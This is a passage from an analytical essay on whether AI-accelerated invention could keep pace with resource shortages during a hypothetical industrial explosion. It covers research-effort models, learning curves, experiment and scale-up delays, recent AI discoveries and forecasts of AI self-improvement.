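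Companies can also develop a solution to a shortage that never arrives. Crawford's *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw* describes how the German industrialist Carl Bosch spent enormous sums on making petrol from coal because he expected oil to run out. New oil fields kept petrol cheap, and Bosch's process made sense mainly for countries that could not import oil. Inventors who remember losses like this one, or Edison's on iron ore, may wait until a shortage is certain.

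### A hundredfold expansion

World industrial output grew about a hundredfold between 1750 and the early 1990s, according to Grubler. That is 6.6 doublings in about 240 years. Growth was faster towards the end, and output rose fortyfold in the last hundred years. Over the whole period, industry replaced most of its methods, including the fuel in its furnaces and the source of its fertiliser. An economy that doubled every year would grow as much in under seven years.

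Critics of growth by copying can cite this history. No economy could have made a hundred times as much iron with charcoal, because there was not enough woodland. If each large expansion depends on new methods, copying today's factories should also fail at some point.

Crawford argues instead that invention has kept up whenever people expected it to fail. In 1909, the US Geological Survey predicted that American oil production would reach zero by about 1935, and in 1924 a prominent geologist expected the world's copper to last barely 20 years. Daly and colleagues similarly say the mining industry has a remarkable record of offsetting depletion through higher productivity.

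Both readings fit the record, because no economy in it tried to grow a hundredfold without inventing anything. Many old methods disappeared because better ones came along, not because they had reached a limit. The next hundredfold expansion may also need less invention than the history suggests. Industry in 1750 depended on wood, animals and farmland, which could not grow much, whereas today it depends mainly on minerals, and its most important metals, iron and aluminium, are very abundant.

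However, past success at inventing new methods is poor evidence about an economy that grows 20 times as fast. Crawford argues that there is plenty of room for growth, partly because deposits of copper, nickel and several other metals are about 100 times annual use or more, but a 100-year supply would last only ten years if annual use rose tenfold.

Delays that hardly mattered in the past would also matter much more. Neodymium magnets came into wide use about 12 years after the cobalt crisis. At 3.5% annual growth, output rises by about half in 12 years. It would grow 37-fold if it doubled every 2.3 years, as in the later stages of Binder's model of the transition, and about 4,000-fold if it doubled every year.

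## Whether faster invention by AI removes the distinction

Neodymium magnets took about 12 years to come into wide use after the cobalt crisis, but people did all the research. AI that could run mines and factories could probably do most research jobs too. It might develop a tin-free solder, or a way to use poorer copper ore, before the old designs stopped working. If new designs always arrived in time, the limits of copying would hardly slow growth.

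AI would probably take over research before it ran factories. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought point out that office work leaves far more records for AI to learn from than manual work does. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI at once, but would need years to build millions of robots. Engineers could therefore have AI work on likely shortages some years before robots began to multiply.

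### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) makes a detailed case for fast invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the effort AI could supply grows at least 25-fold a year, because companies keep adding chips and using them more efficiently. Once AI matched all human researchers, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

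Extra researchers add less and less, because they sometimes duplicate each other's work and because the easiest discoveries come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into one equation:

g = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

- g is the yearly growth of technology.
- S is research effort.
- A is the level of technology, measured by how much the economy produces from the same inputs.
- α is a constant.

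The exponent of 0.75 is an assumption about duplication. The 2.4 comes from Bloom and colleagues, who found that the number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while progress stayed at roughly the same pace. With these exponents, research effort has to rise about ninefold each time technology doubles to keep progress steady.

To make progress ten times as fast, research effort would first have to rise 21.5-fold. It would then have to grow by 40% a year, because researchers would use up the easy ideas ten times as quickly. After ten years, effort would be about 600 times its starting level. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, which is enough for more than 300 years of ordinary progress.

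The important number in an industrial explosion is how much technology would improve before output reached a limit. The table applies the same equation to an economy where output and research effort both double every year. It measures invention in years of ordinary progress, each equal to a 1.25% improvement in technology.

| Research effort when growth begins | Progress while output grows from 1 to 10 times | Progress while output grows from 10 to 100 times |
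|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 8 years | 26 years |
| 100 times as much thinking, with today's laboratories | 46 years | 55 years |
| 100 times as much thinking and 100 times the laboratories | 75 years | 60 years |

How much progress an economy makes while its output grows tenfold depends heavily on how early it expands research. If it started with 100 times today's thinking and laboratories, it would make about as much progress as the world would in the 67 years that tenfold growth ordinarily takes. If it expanded research only as fast as it built robots, it would make just eight years' worth of progress.

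There may be enough computing power for a hundredfold increase in thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that there are about ten million working researchers, so that increase would take about a billion AI researchers. Under Binder's assumptions, the AI chips that could exist by 2030 would be enough to replace about two billion workers, though the computing needed per worker is extremely uncertain.

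The middle row depends on the more doubtful assumption that extra thinking can always make up for missing laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version in which researchers run out of useful work to do in parallel. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that in this version "the case no longer seems clear".

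### What learning curves add

Designs also improve with practice. In many industries, unit cost falls by a similar percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern called a learning curve. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the rate for solar panels, about 20% per doubling, to humanoid robots.

Suppose companies have built 100,000 humanoids, the latest ones cost $100,000 each, and the cost falls 20% each time the total doubles. A robot would then cost $80,000 when the total reaches 200,000 and $64,000 at 400,000. The cost would halve after 3.1 doublings, at about 860,000 robots, and fall to about $2,500 at ten billion.

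Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves to estimate when growth would speed up. If every machine needed to make more machines cost half as much, the same output would buy twice as many, and the growth rate would double. In the studies they collected, halving the cost took one to ten doublings of production in chemicals, one to two and a half in hardware, and about three in the economy as a whole. Computer chips, an outlier, needed only a fifth of a doubling. Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of one to five robot doublings on this evidence.

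The table shows how long growth would take if output first doubled in a year and the growth rate doubled each time costs halved.

| Doublings needed to halve costs | Years to 10 times | Years to 100 times | Years to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If costs halve with every three doublings, learning hardly changes how long tenfold growth takes, because most of the benefit comes later. But oil, silver, tin and perhaps copper would already be running short by the time tenfold growth was reached. Learning would also bring later shortages forward, so researchers would have less time to deal with them.

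Cheaper robots alone would not double the growth rate. In Binder's calculation, robot makers and data centres account for only about 2% of output, so machine tools, steel and buildings would have to become cheaper too. The economy-wide figure of three doublings is therefore a better guide than a learning curve for robots.

Learning curves may also be weaker when production grows this fast, with each doubling lowering costs less. Solar capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold since 1976, doubling about every three years, and laboratories kept inventing better cells throughout. If costs fell partly because of research that takes years, faster production would lower them less with each doubling. However, American shipyards in the Second World War learned quickly while using much the same design, cutting the average time to build a Liberty cargo ship from about 230 days to about 40 within roughly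 three years.

AI might learn more than people do from each machine it built. If it learned ten times as much, each robot would count as ten, which would move the industry 3.3 doublings along the curve and cut costs by about half. That would be a one-time gain unless AI also made costs fall more with each later doubling.

But a design can become much cheaper and still need a scarce material. Solar panels now cost less than 0.5% of what they did in 1976, and most still have silver contacts.

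### When only thinking gets faster

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow research down. One of their replies is that technology can advance quickly on average even if some fields hardly progress, so rapid progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. But a solar factory that has run out of tin needs one particular invention, which may come slowly even when average progress is fast.

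Slow tasks limit research as well as production. In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI gradually automates both, but the slow tasks hold them back, and output in 2060 is only 19% higher than if growth had continued at a constant rate. They describe the numbers as very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly past tasks were automated.

Full automation would remove the weak links that depend on people, but others would remain. For example, a test that has to run for two years would still take two years if a robot ran it.

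Inventing a material or process takes thought (choosing what to try), experiment (making and testing samples) and scale-up (building larger plants until the process works at full size). Suppose a new material takes four years of thought, five of experiment and three of scale-up, or 12 years in total. These figures are illustrative, but the total is the same as for neodymium magnets. The table shows how long the project would take if some of the work were faster, and how much the economy would grow in the meantime.

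| What becomes faster | Years needed | Growth if output doubles every 2.3 years | Growth if output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 37 times | 4,000 times |
| Thought, 100 times | 8 | 11 times | 260 times |
| Thought, 100 times; experiment, 5 times | 4 | 3.4 times | 16 times |
| Thought, 100 times; experiment, 5 times; scale-up, 3 times | 2 | 1.8 times | 4 times |

Making thought a hundred times faster shortens the project by only a third, and infinitely fast thought would save two more weeks. If thought took up nine-tenths of the time, as it might for robot-control software, a hundredfold speedup in thought would make the project about nine times as fast. AI could therefore remove some limits on copying much sooner than others.

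Epoch AI argues that engineers can assess a technology long before anyone builds it, and gives rockets as an example. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, but no rocket got there for another 41 years. The delay is weaker evidence about how long experiments have to take, because few people were funding large rockets for much of that time.

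### Faster experiments and larger plants

Robots could run many tests at once. Testing 1,000 alloys for a week each would take about 19 years with one furnace, but only one week with a thousand. But researchers usually use the results of one round of tests to choose the next. If a project needs six rounds of a month each, it will take at least six months, however many furnaces the laboratory has.

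OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project that ran many tests in parallel over a few rounds. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The task was to make proteins more cheaply in a mixture of ingredients taken from cells, without growing the cells themselves. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds.

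Once GPT-5 had access to relevant papers and data analysis tools, it took three rounds and two months to cut the cost of production by 40% from the previous best. Each round therefore took about three weeks, although researchers can measure results from this kind of reaction the same day. Most of that time probably went on preparation and handling, which further automation could shorten. The project tested only one protein, and people still had to handle ingredients and improve the procedures.

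AI could also reduce the number of rounds by choosing experiments better. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if tests were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to planning them and analysing the results. That could help a great deal when existing data already contain the answer, but it would help much less when nobody has measured the property that matters.

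Simulation can replace some tests. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have taken about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over half a century. Engineers have no comparable dataset on how new solders crack or how catalysts decay after a year in a factory.

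Durability tests are especially hard to shorten, but heat can speed up ageing. Chemists often assume that a reaction doubles in speed with every 10°C rise in temperature. If that holds, testing a part at 50°C above its normal temperature would age it 32 times as fast, so 25 years of ageing would take about nine months. But heat may cause failures that would never happen in normal use, or may not reveal failures caused by damp and vibration. Parts that last only a few years could also be good enough in an economy that doubles every year, and they would need shorter tests.

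Scale-up causes other problems, because a process can behave differently in a larger vessel. A tank ten times as long, wide and tall holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times as much wall area. Each litre then has a tenth as much wall area to lose heat through, so a reaction that was safe in the small tank may overheat. The mixtures in OpenAI's project were also sensitive to scale. Most reactions of this kind yield much more protein in test tubes than in the tiny wells the robots used, because test tubes let in more oxygen and mix the ingredients better.

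Companies could avoid much of this problem by building many small units instead of one large one, which chemical engineers call numbering up. A common rule of thumb is that the cost of a vessel rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6. By that rule, 1,000 small vessels cost about 16 times as much as one vessel with the same total capacity. That would be far too expensive for steel or cement, but it would often be acceptable for a catalyst or a minor metal that makes up a tiny share of a machine's cost.

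An automated economy could also build several competing full-size plants at once and scrap the failures. A working design would then spread quickly, because in an economy that doubles every year, half of all equipment is less than a year old. Scale-up might therefore take one year instead of three, as in the last row of the table, if construction crews could work as fast as Binder expects.

### What AI has invented so far

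AI's most impressive discoveries are in mathematics, where checking an idea needs no laboratory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. A computer can check every step of the proof, and a failed attempt uses only computing time, so AI can make a great many attempts. The result is very strong evidence that AI can solve problems that the best human thinkers had not solved, but weak evidence of how quickly AI could develop a new solder.

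Protein design is a better test, because somebody has to make the protein and see whether it works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, a laboratory tested 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, including at least one for each of the five targets. Specialised models supplied the sequences of amino acids, the protein's building blocks, and chose which candidates to test.

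The success rate was lower than the 19% that the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, originally reported. But a low success rate matters little where tests are cheap. If each design has an 11% chance of working and the results are independent, testing 20 of them gives a 90% chance of at least one success. If each test needed a $50 million pilot plant, the same search would cost $1 billion.

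General-purpose models did better when they had less to change. GPT-6.2 redesigned the loops that six small antibodies use to attach to their targets, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) worked. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude models designed working proteins for 14 of 15 targets. These results show that AI can invent physical things that work in a laboratory. They are weaker evidence about industry, because a protein that attaches to its target still needs much more development before it could become a medicine or a factory product.

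New materials are closer to what an industrial explosion would need. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that none of the compounds was new, partly because the software had misinterpreted X-ray measurements. Today's models might interpret the measurements much better. But even a correctly identified compound would need years of further work at today's pace before a factory could rely on it.

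### How soon AI could do the research

If AI rapidly improved itself, powerful AI might arrive well before robots could run the factories. Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discussed this possibility with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%.

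Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep improving itself without more chips or new data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that it could. Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their own research in 2027, and expects progress to speed up greatly afterwards. Both think either estimate is high enough to need serious planning.

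Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how close AI is to this point. They calculate that progress would accelerate without extra researchers or chips if each one-unit gain on a standard index of AI capability raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual effect is 9% and has been increasing. They also warn that AI could become much better at AI research without becoming equally good at other work.

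Even software research can involve a form of scale-up. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Davidson discuss how some breakthroughs, including the transformer design behind today's language models, show their benefits only in large systems. AI researchers who could run only small experiments might miss them. Davidson still doubts that a shortage of data, or AI that excels only in the laboratory, would prevent an intelligence explosion.

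None of these forecasts covers how long it takes to test a catalyst or start up a refinery. If Kokotajlo is right, AI researchers could arrive while most laboratories still depend on human technicians, so they would produce ideas faster than anyone could test them. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, which would leave more than a decade to build automated laboratories and test substitutes before robots could do every job. New designs would then be more likely to be ready when the first shortages began.
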